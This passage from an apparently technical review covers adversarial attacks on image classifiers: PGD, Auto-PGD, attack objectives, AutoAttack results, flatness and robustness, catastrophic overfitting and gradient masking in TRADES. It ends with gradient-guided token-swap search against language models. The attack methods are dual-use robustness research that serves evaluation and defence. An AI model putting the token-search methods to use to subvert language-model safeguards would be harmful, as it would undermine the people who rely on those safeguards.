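where xₖ is the current image and η is the step size. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. Moves in the same direction reinforce each other, while conflicting ones partly cancel. Durgule cites earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who found that momentum steadied the gradient's direction and made attacks more effective.

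Momentum is more useful on a rugged surface than in a trap. In the one-dimensional example, PGD with steps of 0.25 starts at δ = 0.2 and ends up alternating between 0.45 and 0.70. With momentum, it alternates between about 0.58 and 0.73, which is a smaller swing but still inside the trap.

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines momentum with a step size that adapts as the attack runs:

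1. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted band in one move.
2. The attack keeps a record of the best point so far.
3. At each of several checkpoints, it counts how many steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective. If fewer than 75% did, it halves the step size.
4. It also halves the step size if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the best value hasn't improved since.
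5. After each halving, it returns to the best point and continues from there.

The checkpoints get closer together as the attack proceeds, and in a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At least 17 of the first 22 steps must improve the objective for the attack to keep its initial step size. The long early steps explore the region, and the shorter ones search around the best point found.

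In the one-dimensional example, Auto-PGD starts at δ = 0.2, jumps to 1, then to −0.3, and then to −1, where the margin is −0.1 and the attack succeeds. The long steps carried it over the barrier, and PGD with the same step size would have escaped too. But steps that long can jump back and forth over a small region of errors without landing in it, and Auto-PGD reduces this risk by later halving the step size.

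Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks whose defences masked the gradient, for which a fixed step size of 2ε worked best.

### Changing the objective

Even a thorough search can fail if it optimises the wrong quantity. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255. In the first, the correct class had a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong class 20%, so the attack had failed, yet the cross-entropy loss was 1.196. In the second, the correct class had 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack had succeeded, but the loss was only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would rank the first version higher, even though only the second fools the classifier.

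Restarts and a better step size make an attack more likely to reach the point with the highest loss in the permitted region, but this doesn't help if the classifier gets that point right. Liu and colleagues compared PGD with other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For 1.5% to 3% of images, PGD failed where another attack succeeded, and PGD's failed attempts had higher loss on average than the successful ones.

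The margin avoids this mismatch because it is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. However, it still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio removes that dependence. Written as a quantity for the attacker to drive down, it is

( z_y − max(zᵢ over all i ≠ y) ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the two closest wrong classes have 10 and 4, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at 0.25, and so does adding 50 to each.

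The denominator also changes which images the attack moves toward. With logits of 12, 10 and 9, the margin is still 2, but the ratio is 0.67. The attack therefore moves toward images in which the logit of one wrong class approaches that of the correct class while the others stay lower. The ratio requires at least three classes.

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the loss by running Auto-PGD with four losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Their loss, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by a constant before the softmax. It then adds random noise to the softmax outputs and measures their distance from the one-hot vector for the correct class.

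Jitter found the most errors on all 19 networks, but on most of them accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with the next-best loss. The exception was a network by Jin and Rinard whose logits were all close to zero, so the softmax probabilities hardly changed during an attack. Cross-entropy left that network with 52% accuracy. Rescaling the logits cut this to 18%, and the full Jitter loss cut it to 8%.

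### Choosing which class to attack

The margin compares the correct class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may be a dead end. Consider the earlier example in which the margin peaked at δ = −0.1 and the attack went right from δ = 0 and stopped at the edge. That surface can arise from two wrong classes, A and B, if the correct class leads them by

lead over A = 0.38 − 0.2δ
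lead over B = 0.48 + 0.8δ

At δ = 0, class A is closer than class B, so the attack moves right to reduce the correct class's lead over A. It stops at δ = 1, where that lead is still 0.18. An attack aimed at class B moves left and succeeds once it passes δ = −0.6. The trap existed only because the objective switched between classes, so it disappears when the attacker picks a class in advance.

An attack can also target several wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein ran a targeted version of their ratio loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. The largest gain was on a network by Kim and Wang, which had 48.4% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation, since the targeted attack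 made nine runs per image and the untargeted one made five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

The noise in Jitter has a similar purpose. Schwinn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks caused only a few kinds of mistake, such as confusing cats with dogs. The noise occasionally makes another class look like a better target, so the attack also tries other directions.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, nine targets leave out almost all of them. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine by estimating how far away each class is. For a linear classifier, the straight-line distance to the border with class i is

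( z_y − zᵢ ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖

The numerator is the lead that the attack has to eliminate, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink. A class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1 is 2 away, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient difference of length 6 is 0.5 away. Ranking by logits would put the first class ahead, although the second is closer.

Melamed and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear over the distance of a typical attack for the ranking to be useful. MALT calculates the distance to each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD against the closest nine. In two of their examples, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

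On nine of the most robust published networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and lowered robust accuracy by only a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. Its better choice of targets mainly saved time, making it about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet.

### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

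1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by ε.
2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, moves the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. It runs the classifier once and keeps the change only if the margin falls.
4. It repeats this with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the classifier is wrong or the attack reaches its limit on queries.

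Square perturbations suit convolutional networks because their filters read small patches of the image. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 patches, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same area contains only ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares against an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.05. They needed 401 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, with independent signs.

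A gradient can be zero or misleading at a point even if the margin is lower some distance away. Square Attack can find the lower margin because it compares scores before and after a large change to the input. It can't cross a region where the margin is constant, since no change would look better than any other. It can also get stuck at a point that no single square improves. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant of random search reaches a point with a very small gradient on a smooth surface, but that point could also be in a poor region.

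Square Attack uses less information than a gradient attack, so it should not find many more errors. If it does, masking is a likely cause. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* applies this check to its own defence and reports that Square Attack was weaker than each of the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

A small gap between attacks with and without gradient access is weaker evidence that the gradient-based attacks got stuck. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack with 50 restarts reduced accuracy to 88.25%, and the best attack with full access to the network reduced it to 88.13%. Attackers had spent a lot of computation on that network, so its gradients were usable, but attacks that followed them may have needed many restarts.

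### A test of global optimisers

Global optimisers try to avoid traps by keeping many candidates at once and combining or altering the better ones. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven such optimisers on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

Zarzecki and Arabas first used a local search to check whether the problem had many local optima. The search raised randomly chosen pixel values until the classifier made a mistake, then made each change as small as possible. Repeated runs on the same image produced different changes of different sizes, which they take as evidence of many local optima.

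The result is weak evidence of traps, because the reported end points are successful attacks. Such a search can also end at different points on a very simple surface. For example, if a classifier is wrong whenever u + v exceeds 1, one run may cross that threshold mostly by raising u and another mostly by raising v, with no barrier between the two end points.

Each global optimiser then tested 500 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. The objective was cross-entropy with a penalty on the size of the change. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the seven optimisers had these success rates:

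| ε | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% to 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26% to 61% | 50% to 90% |
| 0.2 | 53% to 97% | 85% to 100% |

The ImageNet rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of only about 20 images. The larger budgets are also generous, since 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, Zarzecki and Arabas report an average of 1 to 16 queries before the first success, depending on the optimiser. These figures appear to count rounds rather than individual queries, which would mean roughly 550 to 8,200 queries. Without the penalty, nearly all successful runs ended in the first round, when the candidates were still mostly random noise, so their success reflects the size of the budget more than any ability to escape a poor region.

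The optimisers ran with default settings, so tuning might improve them, but these results give no reason to prefer global search to gradients on undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 from attacks that tend to fail on different networks, and fixed all the settings so evaluators have nothing to tune. It runs Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy, then targeted Auto-PGD against nine classes, then FAB, and finally Square Attack with 5,000 queries. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the border between two classes, treating the border as flat at each step. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

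AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks that always give the same answer to the same image. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. It was also tested on six networks that make random choices, three of them at two budgets each, and gave lower accuracy than reported in all nine cases.

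The table gives the percentage of images that five of the 49 networks still classified correctly. Each network appears under the name of the researchers who trained it.

| Network | No attack | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
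| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Xiao's network uses the k-winners-take-all defence described earlier, which makes the loss jump when an image changes slightly. FAB found no errors on it, while Square Attack found more than either gradient attack. On Pang's network, Auto-PGD failed on almost every image with cross-entropy as its objective but succeeded on every image with the targeted ratio.

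The targeted version of Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks. Accuracy under it was always within 12 percentage points of accuracy under the best single attack, whereas Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points off. The strongest networks in the test used variations of adversarial training, and most of them lost only a few points.

### Better searches and better objectives

Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 networks lets us estimate how much each kind of improvement contributed. The table shows average robust accuracy. The PGD row gives results for the version with momentum and a fixed step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

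| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with one of the other objectives lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. On average, changing the objective had a larger effect than changing the search method.

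The average covers large differences between networks. With Auto-PGD, switching the objective from cross-entropy to the targeted ratio made a difference of 34 points on Zhang and Xu's network but only half a point on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. The choice of objective made little difference for networks trained to resist ℓ₂ changes.

The two kinds of gain can overlap. A trap is a local minimum of a particular objective, so changing the objective can remove the trap as well as correct the attack's aim. The example with classes A and B shows both effects.

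Liu and colleagues' SDM attack also works mainly by changing the objective. It aims to maximise the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the correct class. Liu and colleagues found that maximising this difference directly tends to end in local optima, so SDM works in stages. It first lowers the correct class's probability, then the second-largest probability, then the third-largest, and so on, to shift more probability to the leading wrong class. Each stage starts where the last one ended, and the whole cycle can repeat.

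The tests of SDM used four versions of a CIFAR-10 network, each with a different form of adversarial training. With 500 steps per image and a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 49.3% of images on average, Auto-PGD with ten restarts on 50.1%, Carlini and Wagner's attack on 52.5% and SDM on 54.3%. Restarts and adaptive steps improved PGD by less than one point, while the two attacks with different objectives beat it by about three and five points. Under an ℓ₂ budget, however, Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse than PGD.

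SDM performed about as well as AutoAttack, so its main advantage is speed. Such comparisons need some caution. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that papers tend to test new attacks and their predecessors under different settings and with different amounts of computation, which can exaggerate the improvement.

AutoAttack is still the standard test in RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran it without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and reported accuracy only about 0.5 percentage points higher than RobustBench's. The paper explains that the attack usually succeeds early on vulnerable images and that extra steps add little on the rest.

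## Whether a flat or smooth loss surface means a robust classifier

Flat regions of the loss surface usually hinder gradient-based attacks. Researchers who train networks often see flatness as a good sign, because networks tend to do better on new data when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. Some have hoped that flatness also indicates robustness to attack. The evidence is mixed, partly because "flat" can describe how the loss varies with either the weights or the input, and partly because the loss can be flat where the classifier is wrong as well as where it is right.

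### Flat over inputs or flat over weights

The loss forms one surface over the inputs, which an attack searches, and another over the weights, which training searches. If the loss stays low at every input within the perturbation budget around an image, the classifier is robust around that image by definition. Flatness close to the image is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the loss may rise steeply elsewhere within the budget, as it can beyond the softmax plateaus described earlier.

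Flatness over the weights means that the loss changes little when the weights change, but a simple calculation suggests a connection to changes in the input. Suppose a network multiplies an input x = 3 by a weight w = 2. Raising the input by 10% changes the product from 6 to 6.6, and so does raising the weight by 10%. If the loss barely changes when w changes by a small percentage, it should also barely change when x changes by the same percentage. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) starts from this argument and points out that a network's non-linear layers complicate it.

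### Flat minima and robust generalisation

The main experimental case for a link concerns the loss under attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They defined the robust loss R(θ) as the cross-entropy loss on adversarial examples that PGD finds for a network with weights θ, and measured flatness as

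average over ν of [ R(θ + ν) ] − R(θ)

where ν is a random change of up to half the size of each layer's weights. They ran PGD again for every changed network. A low value means a flat surface.

Across all the networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, so flatter networks tended to have lower loss under attack. A second measure, which used the most harmful small change to the weights instead of a random one, had a correlation of only 0.54.

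The table shows some of the results. The errors are the percentage of test images that a network misclassified under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Flatness measure | Errors, full training | Errors, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| With adversarial changes to the weights | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
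| With limits on the size of weights | 0.41 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| With a smoother function (SiLU) in place of the ReLU | 1.71 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

After full training, the three methods that favour flat minima (the second to fourth rows) all beat the standard method, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Much of that advantage came from avoiding robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images starts to rise. Stopping the standard method before this happened reduced its errors to 54.6%. Only one of these three methods did better than that, by one percentage point.

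Stutz and colleagues found that stopping training early also selects a flatter point, which fits their account. But it suggests that flatness is often a sign of how far a network has overfitted, more than a separate source of robustness. The SiLU network is an exception to the overall pattern, since it was less flat than the standard network but made fewer errors.

How flat a network appears also depends on the measure. A change of 0.1 to a weight of 1 may have the same effect as a change of 0.2 to a weight of 2, so a network can look flatter just because its weights are larger. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of one network without changing its robustness, its largest curvature fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the weights raised it to 7,936. Their measure avoids this problem by scaling each change to the size of the layer's weights. They also caution against expecting the flatness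 of the loss on unaltered images to track robustness.

### Confidence can make wrong answers flat

Walter and colleagues derived a formula for flatness in a network's last layer of weights. They call the quantity relative sharpness, and a small value means a flat surface. For one image, it is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

where w is the last layer's weights, pⱼ is the probability of class j, and the φᵢ are the features, the numbers that reach the last layer. The middle factor depends on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 50% and about 0.02 when one has 99%. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so κ is the same whether a confident answer is right or wrong.

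Walter and colleagues linked κ to robustness in three steps. Moving an image by a distance d moves its features by at most L · d, where L limits how fast the features can change. Because the last layer is linear, this change in the features has the same effect on the logits as some change in the layer's weights. The curvature of the loss then limits how much that change can raise the loss. At a minimum, where the slope with respect to the weights is zero, the result is

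rise in loss ≤ (L²κ / 2r²) · d² + (N L⁶ / 24r³) · d³

where r is a lower limit on the length of the feature vector and N is the number of weights in the last layer.

A flatter network has a smaller first term, so the theorem supports a link between flatness and robustness close to the image. The second term doesn't depend on κ, so the theorem guarantees only limited protection even for a perfectly flat network. A ten-class ResNet-18 has an N of 5,120. If κ is 0, L and r are both 1, and images are scaled to a length of at most 1, the bound keeps the rise in loss below 0.5 only up to a distance of about 0.13. If L is 10, that distance shrinks to 0.0013. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

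They tested the theory by multiplying the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the surface flatter around the images, and the loss rose less along the path of a weak PGD attack. In one example with a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply.

This kind of flattening can't make a classifier more robust, because it only rescales the logits. For example, in a two-class network where the correct logit leads by 4, multiplying the logits by 5 makes the curvature κ about 340,000 times smaller without removing any errors. Defensive distillation produced its misleading results in much the same way.

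Walter and colleagues also tracked κ during a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. κ peaked when the image crossed the border between two classes, then fell almost to zero as the network's confidence in the wrong class became high. They call the flat region beyond the border the "Uncanny Valley".

A two-class network shows why such a region differs from a plateau that stops an attack. In the table, slope and curvature describe how the cross-entropy loss changes as the margin falls.

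| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The curvature is equally low at both ends, so κ can't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. At a margin of 10, the slope is also tiny and an attack may stall. At −10, the attack has already succeeded, and the loss still rises steadily. Walter and colleagues describe the gradient as nearly vanishing in the flat region, but their formula implies only that the curvature nearly vanishes. If the attack's objective were the probability of the correct class instead of the cross-entropy, the slope would vanish at both ends. An attack can therefore succeed or stall in a flat region, and the attacker has to check the classifier's answer to tell which.

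The analysis focuses on the last layer because, in a ReLU network, the curvature in earlier layers comes from the last one. This isn't true of transformers, whose attention layers can add their own curvature.

### Flat regions of errors help the attacker

Attackers who can't see inside a network often attack a substitute model, hoping the result will also fool the target. An adversarial example in a wide, flat region of high loss should transfer better than one on a narrow peak. Suppose the substitute misclassifies inputs from 0.30 to 0.32 and from 0.60 to 0.90, and the target's ranges are 0.05 higher, at 0.35 to 0.37 and 0.65 to 0.95. An input of 0.31 fools only the substitute, while an input of 0.75 fools both.

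Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* by penalising an attack for steep gradients near the adversarial example. Across seven target networks, the penalty raised the average success rate by 5.3 percentage points for an attack with repeated signed steps and by 7.2 points for a version with momentum.

Computing the penalty exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of time and memory. The full attack, called PGN, instead approximates the curvature from the difference between two gradients. At each step, it picks 20 random points near the current image. At each point, it computes the gradient, takes a short step toward lower loss, computes the gradient again and averages the two gradients.

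The table gives the percentage of images on which attacks built on one network, Inception-v3, fooled three others. The budget was 16/255.

| Target | Momentum | VMI, which samples 20 nearby points | PGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 49.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 10.9% | 25.0% | 45.3% |

PGN computes 40 gradients per step while the momentum attack computes one, so comparing the two overstates the benefit of flatness. VMI is a fairer comparison because it also samples nearby points, though it does so to steady the gradient's direction rather than to find flat regions. PGN still beat VMI by 16 to 20 points.

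A flat region is useful to an attacker only if the loss there is also high, because the classifier still answers correctly where the loss is low. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, use an objective that rewards a high average loss near the adversarial example and penalises variation in that loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes combining flatness with a high loss as a significant challenge. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) adds that an example in an apparently flat region may still fit the substitute network too closely to transfer well.

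Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of why flatness helps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later proved a bound on how often transfer fails. The bound depends on both flatness and how much the substitute and target networks differ, so a flat region on one network does not guarantee success on another.

### Why adversarial training has a rougher surface to descend

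Adversarial training changes the surface over the weights, because the worst input within the budget changes as the network learns. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with one input x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). An attacker can change x by up to ε. When θ is positive, the attacker raises x to 1 + ε, and when θ is negative, the attacker lowers it to 1 − ε. The attacker's best choice jumps at θ = 0, and the slope of the worst-case loss jumps with it:

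just below zero: (1 − ε)/2
just above zero: (1 + ε)/2

With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0 and training converges to a classifier that ignores its input.

Liu and colleagues proved a more general version. In ordinary training on a smooth network, the gradients at two settings of the weights become more alike as the settings get closer. In adversarial training they may differ by an amount proportional to ε however close the settings are, an effect Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering.

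In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the gradients were small at first when the budget was large, and the network was slow to move away from its poor starting weights. The gradient was almost zero at the end of ordinary training but still large at the end of adversarial training, where the weights kept bouncing around. Larger budgets also led to sharper minima.

That last result seems to conflict with the finding of Stutz and colleagues that more robust networks have flatter minima. However, Stutz and colleagues mostly compared networks trained with the same budget, and they adjusted for the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with different budgets and did not adjust their measure of curvature for the size of the weights.

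Raising the budget gradually from zero makes training easier. On MNIST with a final budget of 0.4, it reduced errors under Square Attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it reduced a ResNet-18's errors under Auto-PGD from 57.3% to 55.7%. The MNIST networks were still hard to evaluate, though. PGD with 100 steps found errors on only 10.9% of images after training with the fixed budget and 8.5% after training with the gradual one, about half as many as Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

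### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a one-step attack takes much less computation than training against PGD, but the network's accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while it stays robust to the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

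In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a bump in the loss close to the original image. The one-step attack always moves each pixel by the same amount, so the network learns to classify correctly at that distance but not necessarily at shorter ones. They took a network trained with steps of 8/255 and tested it against one-step attacks of other sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was unexpectedly high at 6/255.

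Suppose, for example, that the margin after moving t/255 in the direction of the attack is (t − 1)(t − 4). The margin starts at 4 and initially decreases. A single step of 8/255 skips the errors between 1/255 and 4/255 and reaches a point where the margin is 28. The attack has therefore increased the margin, which explains how a network's accuracy under a one-step attack can exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. An attack with steps of 2/255 finds an error on its first step.

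The bump is detectable in the gradients. On a nearly linear surface, the gradient at the end of the attack's step points in much the same direction as the gradient at the start. Teymourian and colleagues found that the similarity between the two drops toward zero when catastrophic overfitting begins. In one run, it started to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly diverged. Training already computes nearly everything needed to compare the gradients, so the check adds almost no time.

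Their remedy, SORA, uses the same gradients to choose the length of the step:

step size = 0.02 / (1 − c), up to a maximum of 2ε

Here c is the slope after the step as a fraction of the slope before it, both measured along the attack direction. The formula treats the surface as quadratic, so if a step halves the slope, the loss will peak at twice that step's length. With c = 0.5 the new step is 0.04, or about 10/255, and with c = 0 it is about 5/255. SORA takes a running average of c from earlier batches, then gives each colour value of each pixel a random step between zero and the calculated size.

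SORA's benefit depended on the data. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, a network trained with SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for plain one-step training and 1.9% for each of two earlier remedies. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6%, and the earlier remedies reached 15.5% and 17.2%. Adapting the step size mattered far more than randomising it. Removing the adaptation lowered accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.4%.

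### When TRADES masks the gradient

Training with several attack steps doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that minimises

cross-entropy on the original image + β · (largest change in the output within the budget)

The second term of the TRADES loss measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities from those it gives the original image, regardless of the correct label. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that the same settings could produce either a normal network or one with a masked gradient, depending only on the random seed.

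On CIFAR-100, one normal network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. A network with the same settings and a different seed seemed better under PGD, at 28.7%, but had only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 12.2% on its own, so a gradient-free search could find most of the errors that PGD missed.

Li and colleagues counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 networks were masked at each setting, with a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images in each training update.

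| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped in some cases. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of masked networks from ten to zero, but with β = 1 all ten were still masked. Masking was more common on datasets with more classes. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, it affected none of six networks on CIFAR-10 but all three on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

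The masked networks had very rugged loss surfaces over the inputs. Li and colleagues also measured how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient at PGD's final point applied everywhere. This value, which is zero if following that gradient further would gain nothing, jumped when masking began. The network's accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded its accuracy on unaltered ones, as in catastrophic overfitting. Spikes in the gradient of the second TRADES term, but not in that of the cross-entropy, suggest that the network was overfitting to the attack used in training.

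Accuracy under PGD is a poor way to detect masking, because masking can raise it. Researchers who keep whichever version of a network scores best under PGD may therefore select a masked one. Some networks recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever their measure crossed a threshold. For networks that would otherwise have been masked, the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack fell from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, about the same as for normal networks.

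### Similar loss curves, different robustness

A rugged loss surface is a warning sign in a masked network, but an ordinary-looking loss curve can also mislead about robustness. Durgule recorded the average loss at each step of PGD on two adversarially trained clothing classifiers. With an attack budget of 0.1, the curves were similar and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. With a budget of 0.2, the network trained for the smaller budget had 8.4% robust accuracy, while the other had 68.2%.

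Durgule concludes that the average loss doesn't reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones, but the comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the losses at 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%), so we would expect similar loss curves. The result is better evidence that a loss curve at one budget can't predict robustness at a larger one.

The gradient results fit less well with the idea that a smoother loss surface means a more robust classifier. The network trained for the larger budget had the less steady gradient described earlier, yet it was at least as robust as the other network at both budgets. Durgule used only PGD with three restarts, and a rougher surface may have caused this attack to miss more errors on that network. A test with AutoAttack could show whether its advantage is real.

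## Search over text, where inputs are discrete

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token is halfway between two others, so an attacker can't take a small step along the gradient, as they could with an image. They can only replace tokens, and the gradient is a weaker guide to which replacements will help.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

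The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient of the objective with respect to these numbers, although no real text could change them by a small amount. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the standard estimate for replacing one token with another:

change in objective ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

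A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that a typical search uses the estimates to make a shortlist, runs the model on the shortlisted texts and keeps the best one.

The estimate treats the objective as a straight line between the old token and the new one. Suppose that an embedding is a single number e, the objective to be minimized is e² − e, and the current token is at e = 0, where the slope is −1. For a token at 0.5, the estimated change is −0.5 and the true change is −0.25. For a token at 3, the estimated change is −3, but the objective rises by 6. The search would therefore rank the token at 3 first, although the token at 0.5 is the better choice. An image attack could move to 0.1, where the estimate is nearly right, and then compute a new gradient.

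*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, deals with this by searching only among tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's. This makes the estimates more accurate but leaves fewer swaps to choose from.

### When no single swap helps

Suppose a researcher wants a two-token text that a model associates with California, and the objective also penalises unnatural wording. The search starts at "New York". Let u be 0 for "New" and 1 for "Los", let v be 0 for "York" and 1 for "Angeles", and let the objective be

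f(u, v) = 2(u − v)² − (u + v) + 1

The search succeeds when f falls below zero.

| Text | Estimate from the gradient at "New York" | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1 | 1 |
| Los York | 0 | 2 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | −1 | −1 |

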